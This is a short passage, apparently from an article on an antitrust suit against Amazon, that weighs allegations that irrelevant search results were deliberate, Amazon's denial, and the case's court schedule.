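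If the allegation is true, the irrelevant results were a deliberate choice, and better monitoring or a more accurate ranker would not have removed them. The support agent's claim that Amazon's price sort showed only the products that contributed most to sales would also be more believable, though the complaint does not establish it. Lawyers choose the passages that help their case, so the internal documents quoted in a lawsuit are even more selective than those in a leak.

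Amazon denies breaking the law, and its general counsel called the suit "wrong on the facts and the law". In September 2024 the judge allowed most of the case to proceed. At that stage a court assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling does not confirm what Bezos said or why. As of late 2025, a trial without a jury was scheduled for February 2027.
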